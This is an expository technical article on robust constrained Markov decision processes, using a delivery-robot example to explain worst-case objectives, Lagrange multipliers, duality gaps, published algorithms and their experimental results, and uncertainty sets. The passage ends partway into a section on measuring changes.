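# Robust constrained Markov decision processes and mirror descent policy optimisation

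## The problem: keeping within limits when the environment differs from the model

In a robust constrained Markov decision process (RCMDP), a planner looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that minimises one expected cost while keeping other expected costs under fixed limits. The limits must still hold if the real environment differs somewhat from the planner's model of it. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour through trial and feedback. It arises when engineers train a controller in a simulator and then run it in the real world. Mirror descent policy optimisation is one approach to the problem. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy by small multiplicative changes and changing a simulated worst-case environment. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision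 Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) applies this method to RCMDPs.

### Decisions, costs and limits

Underneath lies the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated decisions that came out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, a transition kernel and a cost function. The transition kernel $p(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$ when the decision-maker takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the current state and action only, whatever happened earlier. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value under the kernel $p$ is the expected discounted sum of costs:

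$$V^0_{\pi,p}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_0(s_t,a_t)\ \middle|\ s_0\sim\rho,\ \pi,\ p\right],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

The MDP problem is to find $\min_\pi V^0_{\pi,p}$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later costs count for less and keeps the infinite sum finite. A steady cost of $q$ per step adds up to $q/(1-\gamma)$, which for $\gamma=0.99$ is $100q$. Many papers maximise rewards instead. A reward is a negative cost, so converting between the two flips the signs and turns every "min" into a "max", which is easy to get wrong when comparing papers.

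For example, a delivery robot might decide once per parcel whether to drive fast or slowly. Each run ends on time, late, or with the robot hitting something. The cost to minimise is lateness, which is 1 for a late arrival and 0 otherwise. There is only one decision, so nothing is discounted and the value is the probability of arriving late. If the robot drives fast, it arrives on time with probability 0.8, arrives late with probability 0.1, and hits something with probability 0.1. If it drives slowly, it arrives on time with probability 0.6, arrives late with probability 0.4, and never hits anything.

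A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds limits. Besides $c_0$ there are constraint costs $c_1,\dots,c_m$, each with its own expected discounted sum $V^j_{\pi,p}$ and a limit $b_j$:

$$\min_\pi V^0_{\pi,p}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^j_{\pi,p}\le b_j,\quad j=1,\dots,m.$$

Some papers, including Bossens and Nitanda's, write the limit as zero, which gives the same problem if $(1-\gamma)b_j$ is subtracted from the constraint cost at every step. In a continuing task, the limit must be converted to a rate per step to judge whether it is strict. With $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 0.12 on the discounted sum of hits allows a steady rate of only 0.0012 hits per step.

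For the robot, let hits be the constraint cost, with a limit of 0.12, and let $x$ be the probability of driving fast. Expected lateness is $0.1x+0.4(1-x)=0.4-0.3x$, and expected hits are $0.1x$. At $x=1$, expected hits are 0.1, which is within the limit, so the best policy is to always drive fast, with expected lateness of 0.1.

That policy counts as feasible even though it hits something on one run in ten, because a CMDP limits the average cost. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) argue that a single severe violation can be catastrophic however small the cumulative cost is, so they limit the largest cost along a trajectory instead. An expected-cost limit, even a robust one, is unsuitable where a single bad event is intolerable.

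### When the model is wrong

All these numbers come from the nominal model, the estimated kernel or simulator from which training starts. Bossens (2023) notes in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that learning in a simulated environment can be safer than learning in the true one. But simulators rely on approximations and incomplete measurement of the real system, and kernels estimated from data have sampling error.

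Constraints are especially exposed to such errors because using more of the budget can usually lower the cost, so the best policy for the nominal model tends to use all of it. Any error in the wrong direction then puts the policy over the limit. The robot has some slack because $x$ cannot go above 1, but only 0.02. If the engineers had estimated the hit rate from 100 fast runs, the standard error around a true rate of 0.1 would be 0.03, which is too large for them to tell a safe robot from an unsafe one.

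A mismatch between the model and the environment can also reduce performance on the objective. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* gives a simple example in its 2026 experiments on the gambler's problem, where an agent tries to reach a target sum through a series of bets. The agent planned with one probability of winning a bet and then played with another. When a standard tree-search planner assumed a probability of 0.5 or more, it chose a single aggressive bet, which failed badly if the true probability was lower. Robust versions of the planner tended to make a sequence of smaller bets and keep some capital in reserve. The experiment had no safety limit, so it shows only the effect on performance.

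A robust MDP (RMDP) deals with this by replacing the one kernel with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible kernels, and judging each policy by its value under the worst of them:

$$\min_\pi\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}V^0_{\pi,p}.$$

Researchers usually describe the inner maximum as the move of an adversary, though a real opponent need not exist. In *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the decision-maker picks a policy, and the adversary observes it and then picks the probabilities that make that policy perform worst.

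In the robot example, suppose the adversary can move up to 0.1 of probability from "on time" to "late" or "hit" under "fast". The probabilities for "slow" do not change.

| | On time | Late | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fast, nominal model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fast, worst for lateness | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fast, worst for hits | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Worst-case lateness is $0.2x+0.4(1-x)=0.4-0.2x$, which is still lowest at $x=1$. The optimal policy in the RMDP is therefore also to drive fast all the time, and hits can rise to 0.2, well over the limit of 0.12. The robot can still exceed the limit if the limit is checked only in the nominal model, or if robustness is applied only to the objective.

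### The robust constrained problem

The RCMDP asks for both at once:

$$\min_\pi\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}V^0_{\pi,p}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p_j\in\mathcal{P}}V^j_{\pi,p_j}\le b_j,\quad j=1,\dots,m.$$

MDPs, CMDPs and RMDPs are all special cases of RCMDPs. An RCMDP becomes a CMDP if $\mathcal{P}$ holds a single kernel, and an RMDP if there are no constraints, as Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. If both conditions hold, it is a plain MDP.

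The robot's worst-case hits are $0.2x$, so keeping them within the limit of 0.12 requires $x\le 0.6$. Worst-case lateness falls as $x$ rises, so the robust solution is $x=0.6$, with worst-case lateness of 0.28.

| Policy | Lateness, nominal | Lateness, worst case | Hits, nominal | Hits, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| $x=0.6$ | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
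| $x=0$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

If the nominal model is correct, protecting against model error makes the robot late on 22% of runs instead of 10%. How much of this extra lateness is worth accepting depends on whether the 0.1 that the adversary may move is a realistic size for the model's error or too large.

No single environment produces both 0.28 and 0.12. The adversary can move only 0.1 of probability, but the formula computes the two worst cases separately, so the adversary can move the full 0.1 towards lateness in one and the full 0.1 towards hits in the other. One alternative, the robust Lagrangian, evaluates the objective and constraints together in a single worst-case environment.

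The guarantee also covers only the kernels in $\mathcal{P}$. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, give the example of a car merging into a busy lane, where an aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block it. They argue that a fixed set around a nominal model cannot capture such reactions. This seems a little too strong, since the worst kernel in the formula above already varies with the policy. But a set based on estimation error alone may well leave out the behaviour of a driver who refuses to yield.

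The value $x=0.6$ means that the robot randomises. This is never necessary in a plain MDP, where some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives a two-state example with a constraint in which the best policy mixes two actions, and the right mixture depends on where the process is likely to start. The robot's deterministic choices are to break the limit or to accept lateness of 0.4. Randomising reduces worst-case lateness to 0.28, but the limit then holds only as an average that includes the robot's own random choices. On the runs when it drives fast, the probability of a hit can still be 0.2. Designers who cannot accept this, or who cannot explain a random choice to a customer, have to restrict themselves to deterministic policies. The same post proves that even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy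 exists is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently on every instance).

### Multipliers

Planners solve plain MDPs by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the values of later states, or by linear programming. Kitamura and colleagues explain why neither method works for RCMDPs. Dynamic programming requires the remainder of an optimal plan to be optimal itself, and this can fail under constraints. Robustness makes the problem non-convex, which rules out linear programming. Most work therefore uses multipliers.

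A multiplier $\lambda_j\ge 0$ is a weight on constraint $j$, and with it the constraint moves into the objective:

$$\min_\pi\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\left[\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}V^0_{\pi,p}+\sum_{j=1}^m\lambda_j\left(\max_{p_j\in\mathcal{P}}V^j_{\pi,p_j}-b_j\right)\right].$$

If the policy keeps every limit, each term in the round brackets is zero or negative, so $\lambda=0$ gives the maximum and leaves only the original objective. If the policy breaks a limit, the corresponding multiplier can grow without bound, making the maximum infinite. The unconstrained problem therefore has the same solution as the constrained one. In practice, an algorithm raises a multiplier slightly when the measured constraint cost is above its limit and lowers it, but never below zero, when the cost is below the limit.

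The robot shows how this works and where it goes wrong. The bracketed expression is

$$0.4-0.2x+\lambda(0.2x-0.12).$$

For $\lambda<1$ the minimum is at $x=1$, and for $\lambda>1$ it is at $x=0$. At $\lambda=1$ the terms in $x$ cancel and every policy scores 0.28. This multiplier is the rate at which worst-case lateness falls as the limit on hits is relaxed. Relaxing the limit by 0.01 lowers worst-case lateness by 0.01, so each extra hit allowed means one fewer late parcel. But knowing the right multiplier does not identify the right policy, because with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, always driving fast scores as well as the safe mixture. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes this point for CMDPs in general. Finding the best multipliers, combining everything into one objective and solving the resulting MDP is not enough, since many policies may tie and some of them break the constraints.

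Algorithms also tend to swap the order, choosing the multipliers first and the policy second. For the robot, both orders give 0.28, but in a general RCMDP the two answers can differ by an amount called the duality gap. Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that their algorithm was guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy. They withdrew the claim in an erratum, which states that the task is NP-hard even when the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. The assumptions behind any claim to solve RCMDPs efficiently and in general therefore need checking.

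### Where the framework came from

Research on constraints came before research on robustness. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) treated a single controller with several objectives, such as delays, losses and throughput, and minimised one cost subject to limits on the others.

The robust half comes mainly from Iyengar (2005) and from Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Both address the concern that the best policy can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which planners have to estimate, and both extend dynamic programming to the worst case. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that for well-chosen uncertainty sets this requires almost no extra computation. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time, even with only a crude guess at the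 level of uncertainty.

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, combined robust and constrained MDPs, mainly to help transfer policies from simulators to the real world. Their experiment was small, covering a single inventory-management task. Unsurprisingly, the policy with neither robustness nor constraints earned a slightly higher expected return than the robust ones. They plotted only returns, so it is unclear how well any of the policies kept to its budget.

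### The order of the work

The first step in solving an RCMDP is to decide whether lateness and hits have separate worst cases in the objective or share one. The second is to choose the uncertainty set, which for the robot means asking where the figure of 0.1 came from and why only "fast" is in doubt. The next step is to find the worst environment for a given policy, which can be read off a table for the robot but needs a separate optimisation in larger problems. The policy and the multipliers are then updated against that environment, and because the worst case may change with the policy, the two computations have to alternate. If the method has a guarantee, the next step is to check which objective and uncertainty set it covers, and whether it assumes exact values or estimates from simulated runs. The last step is to hold the finished policy fixed and compute its worst-case lateness and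 its worst-case hits separately.

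## Choosing the objective: separate worst cases or one shared worst case

The delivery robot's robust policy drives fast with probability 0.6, and its worst-case lateness of 0.28 and worst-case hits of 0.12 occur in two different environments. The full RCMDP requires the policy to withstand both, which is sensible because the designer does not know which environment the robot will meet. But this makes training awkward, since a simulator runs one transition kernel at a time. Researchers have therefore tried objectives that are easier to simulate, some of which give weaker protection.

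### Protecting one quantity only

Russel and colleagues start from the full problem, with one worst kernel for the cost and another for the constraint. Both kernels appear in the gradient they derive for their algorithm, robust constrained policy gradient (RCPG). They then argue that a single kernel should generate both the cost and the constraint cost, because in reality both arise on the same trajectory, and they let the designer pick whichever of the two kernels matters more. Any one environment does have a single kernel, but using only one changes the problem, because the policy also has to be safe in the environment that is worst for the other quantity.

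Suppose the robot's designer picks the kernel that is worst for lateness. The probability of a hit is then $0.1x$, which never reaches the limit of 0.12, so training ends at $x=1$, where the probability of a hit can be as high as 0.2 under another kernel. With the kernel that is worst for hits, training ends at the right policy, $x=0.6$, but the designer sees a lateness of 0.22 instead of the worst-case 0.28. A second constraint, such as battery use, might have yet another worst kernel, and RCPG would leave that constraint unprotected.

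The name of the problem doesn't reliably indicate which version a paper solves. Bossens writes "the RCMDP objective" with a single kernel, the one worst for the return, and adds that it may instead be the one worst for the constraint.

### Running several simulators

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) uses separate worst cases for the return and the constraint cost. Its objective, R3C (robust return, robust constraint), is the full RCMDP with rewards in place of costs. The algorithm learns two value functions for the current policy, one for the worst-case return and one for the worst-case constraint cost. It multiplies the second by the multiplier and subtracts the result from the first. It finds the worst cases by running copies of the simulator with different settings, such as different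 pole lengths in a balancing task, for one step each from the current state.

R3C covers only the environments it has copies of, and there cannot be many copies. Bossens gives four as an example. The computation also grows with the number of copies and, as Bossens and Nitanda point out, with the number of constraints. R3C is also stricter than it needs to be, because the adversary may switch copies at every step. The policy must therefore cope with a pole that is long at one moment and short at the next, although a real pole's length doesn't change.

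Mankowitz and colleagues also offer a variant that needs less computation. It applies robustness only to the constraint and uses the ordinary expected return. They recommend it where changes in the environment affect the constraint much more than the return. For the robot, it also gives $x=0.6$.

### Sharing one worst case

The robust Lagrangian of Bossens adds up the cost and the weighted constraint costs first, and then looks for the one kernel that makes the sum worst. With costs to minimise and limits $b_j$, it is

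$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\left[V^0_{\pi,p}+\sum_{j=1}^m\lambda_j\left(V^j_{\pi,p}-b_j\right)\right].$$

One simulator is enough for any number of constraints. While the multipliers are fixed, the sum equals, up to a constant, the value of the single cost $c_0+\sum_j\lambda_jc_j$. The problem is then an RMDP without constraints, which the planner can solve by robust dynamic programming.

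Robust value iteration fails with separate worst cases even when the multipliers are fixed, as Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*. Value iteration passes one number back from each state, but two states can have the same weighted sum and divide it differently between cost and constraint cost. That division matters to two separate adversaries, though not to one who cares only about the sum, so one number per state is too little information. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove more generally that no one-step update can both converge to the right combined value for every policy and let the planner pick the best action state by state.

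The drawback of a shared worst case is that the adversary must use one kernel against both the cost and the constraint. If the multiplier is small, the worst kernel for their weighted sum mainly raises the cost, and training hardly tests the constraint.

| Objective | What it protects | What it leaves out | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPG, kernel worst for the cost | The cost | Every constraint in its own worst kernel | One simulator |
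| RCPG, kernel worst for one constraint | That constraint | The cost and any other constraints | One simulator |
| R3C | The cost and the constraints | Environments not among the copies | Several simulators at every step |
| Robust Lagrangian | The weighted sum | Whatever the current weights make unattractive to the adversary | One simulator; dynamic programming at fixed multipliers |
| Full RCMDP | The cost and every constraint | Nothing inside the uncertainty set | A worst case for each quantity; NP-hard in general |

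### Inventory and navigation tests

Bossens compared several of these objectives on one inventory task and two navigation tasks. Data collected by a random policy first gave a nominal model and an uncertainty set. Bossens then trained each algorithm for 5,000 episodes and tested it in changed environments. Three versions of RCPG differed only in whether they used the worst-case kernel for the return, the constraint or the Lagrangian. Adversarial RCPG also used the robust Lagrangian but moved the kernel gradually away from the nominal model. CPG included constraints but not robustness, and PG included neither.

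In the inventory task, a shop ordered stock to meet random demand, and the constraint cost counted items ordered above a purchasing limit. The tests used nine demand distributions. The navigation tasks used a five-by-five grid. In Navigation 1, each step on a grey cell added 1 to the constraint cost, which had a limit of 3. Test 1A varied the probability that a move succeeded, and test 1B varied how many moves had shifted outcomes. In Navigation 2, each step added 0.1 on a grey cell and 1 on a red cell, with a limit of 0.4. Test 2A again varied the probability of success, while test 2B set it to 0.5 and sent every failed move in the worst direction.

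The scores below are penalised returns, meaning the return minus 500 times the amount by which the constraint cost exceeds its limit. Scores are rounded to whole numbers, and higher is better.

| Test | Adversarial RCPG | RCPG, Lagrangian | RCPG, return | RCPG, constraint | CPG | PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,059 ± 1,342 | 32 ± 26 | −3,843 ± 1,568 | −7,812 ± 2,148 | −3,977 ± 1,244 | −28,092 ± 913 |
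| Navigation 1A | −77 ± 20 | −191 ± 9 | −4,826 ± 4,538 | −200 ± 0 | −134 ± 20 | −9,444 ± 6,307 |
| Navigation 1B | −72 ± 19 | −274 ± 82 | −4,751 ± 3,966 | −735 ± 312 | −124 ± 19 | −8,686 ± 5,718 |
| Navigation 2A | −48 ± 10 | −317 ± 282 | −276 ± 224 | −31 ± 8 | −259 ± 218 | −512 ± 299 |
| Navigation 2B | −1,437 ± 107 | −1,451 ± 222 | −1,825 ± 392 | −1,259 ± 101 | −1,682 ± 421 | −2,396 ± 547 |

Adversarial RCPG came first or second in every test. The three RCPG versions give the cleanest comparison of the objectives because they differ in nothing else, but their results are mixed. The Lagrangian version was the best of the three on inventory and Navigation 1, and the constraint version was the best on Navigation 2, where staying within the limit was harder than reaching the goal. On Navigation 1, none of the three found a way to the goal, and plain CPG did better than all of them, so Adversarial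 RCPG's good results on that task must be due in large part to the gradual adversary. On inventory, the gradual adversary seems to have made results worse.

Two details of the tests limit what they show about robustness. First, the trained policies always took their most probable action. The delivery robot would then always drive fast instead of doing so with probability 0.6, which breaks the limit, so such tests can penalise an algorithm for finding the right randomised policy. Second, test 2B lies far outside the uncertainty set. The set for Navigation 2 let each next-state distribution change by at most 0.085, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Lowering the chance of success from 1 to 0.5 makes that sum about 1. No robustness guarantee covers such a large shift, and the scores suggest that every algorithm went well over the limit.

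### Choosing the multiplier after the policy

Bossens and Nitanda put the multiplier inside the maximum:

$$\min_\pi\ \sup_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\left[V^0_{\pi,p}+\sum_{j=1}^m\lambda_j\left(V^j_{\pi,p}-b_j\right)\right].$$

This problem is identical to the full RCMDP if the multipliers have no upper bound, though they call it "related". The reason is the same as when each worst case has its own kernel. If a policy breaks a limit under any kernel in the set, the adversary can pick that kernel and let the multiplier grow, so the policy's objective value is infinite. Otherwise the adversary's best multipliers are zero under every kernel, and the objective is the worst-case cost, $\sup_p V^0_{\pi,p}$.

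A shared kernel works as well as separate kernels here because the adversary sees the policy before choosing the multiplier. If the robot drives fast too often, the adversary picks "hit" and a very large multiplier. If the robot is safe, the adversary picks "late" and a multiplier of zero.

In practice, algorithms cap the multipliers, and the equality then holds only approximately. With a cap of $\Lambda>1.5$, the robot's best policy is

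$$x=\frac{0.6\,\Lambda}{\Lambda-0.5},$$

and its worst-case hits exceed the limit by $0.06/(\Lambda-0.5)$. A cap of 10 gives $x=0.632$ and hits of 0.126. A cap of 500, the largest multiplier in Bossens's experiments, makes the excess only 0.00012. With separate worst cases, any cap above 1 gives exactly 0.6.

### Choosing the multiplier first

Most algorithms reverse this order, holding the multiplier fixed while they improve the policy and the kernel, and then adjusting it. Bossens writes the problem this way, with the multiplier outermost, and the robot example then has a different answer.

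Moving 0.1 of probability from "on time" to "late" raises the weighted sum by $0.1x$, and moving it to "hit" raises the sum by $0.1\lambda x$. So the adversary chooses "late" if $\lambda<1$ and "hit" if $\lambda>1$, and the robot has to minimise

$$L(x,\lambda)=\begin{cases}0.4-0.2x+\lambda(0.1x-0.12) & \text{if } \lambda\le 1,\\ 0.4-0.3x+\lambda(0.2x-0.12) & \text{if } \lambda\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

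| Multiplier | Adversary's choice | Robot's best reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Late | $x=1$ | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Late | $x=1$ | 0.19 |
| 1 | Either | $x=1$ | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | Hit | Any $x$ | 0.22 |
| 2 | Hit | $x=0$ | 0.16 |

The highest score is 0.22, at a multiplier of 1.5. The true optimum is 0.28, so the duality gap is 0.06. This gap exists even though the robot's problem satisfies Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly within every limit under every kernel. Driving slowly easily meets this requirement because the robot then never hits anything.

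If the robot knew it was in the "hit" environment, it would choose $x=0.6$ and be late on 22% of runs. If it knew it was in the "late" environment, it would always drive fast and be late on 20%. Choosing the multiplier first gives the worse of these two figures, 0.22, which is the right answer for a robot that can identify its environment before choosing a policy. The true optimum is higher because one policy has to serve both environments.

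This reading extends beyond the example under two assumptions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) discusses a form of strong duality (a gap of zero) for RMDPs without constraints, in which it makes no difference whether the decision-maker or the adversary moves first. Suppose this holds for the weighted sum at every multiplier, and the CMDP for each single kernel also has no gap. Then choosing the multiplier first gives the optimal cost for a planner who knows the kernel, taken at the kernel where that cost is highest. The strong duality result for RMDPs concerns the order of policy and kernel, so it does not show that the order of policy and multiplier can be swapped.

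The gap can produce a wrong policy if the multiplier starts too low, even though $x=0.6$ is one of the best replies at $\lambda=1.5$. If an algorithm starts with a multiplier below 1, the adversary picks "late", the robot always drives fast, and measured hits are 0.1. This is under the limit, so the algorithm lowers the multiplier until it reaches zero and stays there. The resulting policy can hit something on 20% of runs, but this does not show up in training. An algorithm that starts between 1 and 1.5 measures hits of 0.2 and raises the multiplier, while one that starts above 1.5 measures no hits and lowers it, so with small steps both move towards 1.5. Bossens started the multiplier at 50 for inventory and at 1 for navigation, because agents could not keep the navigation limits until they had learned workable routes.

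A better search over multipliers does not always help either. If the limit on hits were 0.15, the robot's true optimum would be $x=0.75$, with worst-case lateness of 0.25. A multiplier of 1.5 would score 0.175 and a multiplier of 0 would score 0.20, so the best multiplier would be 0. The best policy for that multiplier is to always drive fast, which is unsafe.

Bossens and Nitanda state that, under Slater's condition, the policy that optimises the robust Lagrangian satisfies the worst-case constraints and, "due to complementary slackness", optimises the worst-case value. This conclusion is correct if the multiplier is chosen after the policy. However, complementary slackness is a property of saddle points, where neither the policy nor the multiplier can do better by changing alone, and no saddle point exists when there is a duality gap. A convergence theorem for the robust Lagrangian therefore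 has to specify whether the policy or the multiplier is chosen first.

### Why separate worst cases can also leave a gap

With separate worst cases, the robot example has no gap. At $\lambda=1$ every policy scores 0.28, which is the true optimum. There is no gap because the robot makes only one decision, so worst-case lateness and worst-case hits are both straight-line functions of $x$. In a longer task, the probability of an action affects how often the process returns to the same state, so the functions curve.

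Ordinary CMDPs also have curved functions, but they have no duality gap. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the standard proof. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Every cost is a linear function of this measure, and the measures of all policies form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. The CMDP is therefore a linear program, and linear programs with a solution have no duality gap.

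The usual proof that there is no duality gap requires a single transition kernel. In an RCMDP, the worst-case kernel changes with the policy and differs between the cost and each constraint. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) points out that the occupancy measures under worst-case kernels need not form a convex set. The usual proof therefore doesn't apply, although this doesn't show that a gap exists.

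Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, supply an example that does have one. Their process starts in state $s_0$. Action $a_0$ keeps it there. Action $a_1$ keeps it there with probability $p$ and otherwise sends it to $s_1$, from which it always returns on the next step. The agent earns 1 for each step in $s_0$, discounted by $\gamma=0.5$, and must also collect a discounted total of at least $\rho$ for steps in $s_1$. The adversary chooses $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75. If $q$ is the probability of $a_1$, the two worst-case values are

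$$V_0=\frac{1}{0.5+0.1875\,q},\qquad V_1=\frac{0.125\,q}{0.5+0.0625\,q}.$$

The main reward is lowest at $p=0.25$, where the process leaves $s_0$ most often, and the constraint reward is lowest at $p=0.75$.

Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for $\rho=1$, but this is wrong because $V_1$ is at most 2/9, so no policy can meet the constraint. Their formula for the best policy would require taking $a_1$ with probability 8. The example still has a duality gap with $\rho=0.1$, where the constraint is easy to meet because $q=1$ gives $V_1=0.222$. The best policy is then $q=0.421$, with value 1.727. Choosing the multiplier first gives 1.755, so the gap is 0.027, or about 1.6% of the optimum. With separate worst cases, strong duality can therefore fail even when Slater's condition holds and the adversary controls only one probability.

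At every multiplier, the agent's best reply is $q=0$ or $q=1$. Because of the gap, the optimal $q=0.421$ is never tied for best, unlike the robot's 0.6, which was tied at a multiplier of 1.5. An algorithm that fully optimises the policy before each change to the multiplier will therefore jump between the two extremes.

Ganguly and colleagues conclude from the lack of strong duality that methods based on multipliers are "not applicable" to RCMDPs. This goes further than the evidence, because a duality gap does not rule out convergence to the right policy, as Ma and colleagues note. The gap does rule out the standard proof of convergence, and both groups propose algorithms that avoid multipliers.

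### Policies drawn once per episode

Zhang and colleagues prove that strong duality holds in RCMDPs with separate worst cases, provided Slater's condition is met. This does not contradict the counterexample, because the two results concern different kinds of policy. Ma and colleagues let the agent randomise afresh at each step, whereas Zhang and colleagues have it draw one deterministic policy at the start of an episode and follow it to the end. Zhang and colleagues define the worst-case value of such a mixture of policies as the average of its members' worst-case values, as if the adversary saw which policy the agent had drawn. This definition makes the value linear in the mixing probabilities, so a standard theorem of convex optimisation applies.

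In the counterexample, if the agent plays $a_0$ throughout on 55% of episodes and $a_1$ throughout on the other 45%, the constraint value is $0.45\times 0.222=0.1$, exactly as required. The main reward is $0.55\times 2+0.45\times 1.4545=1.755$, the value that step-by-step randomisation could not reach. So both results are correct, and their numbers agree.

Drawing once per episode never helps in an ordinary CMDP, because for any single kernel some step-by-step policy has the same occupancy measure as the mixture. It helps here because the matching policy depends on the kernel. Matching the 55/45 mixture takes $q=0.421$ at $p=0.75$, where the constraint is hardest to meet, but $q=0.373$ at $p=0.25$, where the main reward is lowest, so no single step-by-step policy matches it at both.

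Whether such a mixture is acceptable depends on the task. In 55% of episodes, the agent in the example collects nothing towards the constraint. A robot that drew "always fast" in the morning would break its limit all day, and only the average over many days would comply. Ganguly and colleagues add a practical drawback: the mixture grows with training because it contains every policy learned so far.

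Zhang and colleagues also identify a case in which separate and shared worst cases coincide. With probability $\beta$, the adversary sends the process to a state of its choice. One of the available states is a fail state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns neither reward nor anything towards its constraints. The fail state is the worst destination for every quantity, so a single kernel is worst for all of them, whatever the policy. The RCMDP then becomes an ordinary CMDP with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\beta)$, and under Slater's condition it has no gap even for step-by-step policies. The assumption about the fail state is easy to violate. For example, a breakdown would be the worst outcome for the delivery robot's lateness but the best for its collisions, since it would prevent them.

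### Checking the policy afterwards

Whichever objective a designer trains with, they can check the final policy without relying on multipliers by holding the policy fixed and computing the worst case of the cost and of each constraint separately. This is much easier than finding the best policy, at least when the adversary chooses independently for each state and action. For a robot whose multiplier had fallen to zero, the check would reveal the problem by giving worst-case hits of 0.2.

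The multiplier is still useful at this stage because, at any multiplier, the lowest score over all policies is at most the true optimum, provided the minimisation is exact. If a designer finds a lowest score of 0.22 at a multiplier of 1.5, and measures a worst-case lateness of 0.28 for a policy that stays within the limit, then no safe policy can reduce worst-case lateness by more than a further 0.06.

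## Saying what the adversary may change

The delivery robot's adversary could move 0.1 of probability, and only when the robot drove fast. In a larger problem, the designer has to decide which transition probabilities may vary, whether they vary separately or together, how to measure a change and how large a change to allow. The costs may be uncertain too. Attacks on observations or actions differ from these disturbances because they leave the transition probabilities unchanged.

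### Separate choices for each state

An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary picks the next-state distribution for each state and action from a separate set, whatever it picks elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a},\qquad \mathcal{P}_{s,a}\subseteq\Delta(S),$$

where $\Delta(S)$ is the set of all probability distributions over states. It is s-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for each state, but makes one joint choice for all the actions there:

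$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s},\qquad \mathcal{P}_{s}\subseteq\Delta(S)^{A}.$$

Suppose the robot reaches a junction where one of two corridors is blocked, and it doesn't know which. An s-rectangular set can express this, and a robot that picks a corridor at random gets through half the time. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, each corridor may be blocked regardless of the other, so both may be blocked at once and no policy can guarantee getting through even half the time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains that an (s,a)-rectangular adversary in effect chooses after seeing the action, while an s-rectangular one chooses after seeing the state but before the action. Random choices can therefore help against the s-rectangular adversary but not the (s,a)-rectangular one, so long as there are no constraints.

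Rectangularity makes the worst case computable because it turns the adversary's problem, for a fixed policy, into an MDP. The adversary's "action" in state $s$ is its choice of $p_s\in\mathcal{P}_s$, and it tries to maximise the cost. Its choices in different states don't restrict each other, so the worst-case values satisfy

$$V(s)=\max_{p_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_s(s'\mid a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

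A planner can start from any guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$ and requires one small optimisation per state instead of one large optimisation over the whole kernel.

Rectangular sets lead to excessive caution. Suppose a robot passes through two corridors, a cleaning crew is working in one of them, and the robot has a 0.2 probability of hitting something in the corridor where the crew is. The expected number of hits is 0.2 whichever corridor that is. But a rectangular set that allows for the crew in either corridor also allows for it in both, which raises the worst-case expected number to 0.4. The same problem arises with sampling errors, because independent errors in a hundred estimates will rarely all make the outcome worse, yet the worst case in a rectangular set assumes that they do. *Policy Gradient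 Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that the statistically optimal sets are often ellipsoids around the estimated kernel, which are not rectangular.

### Measuring a change

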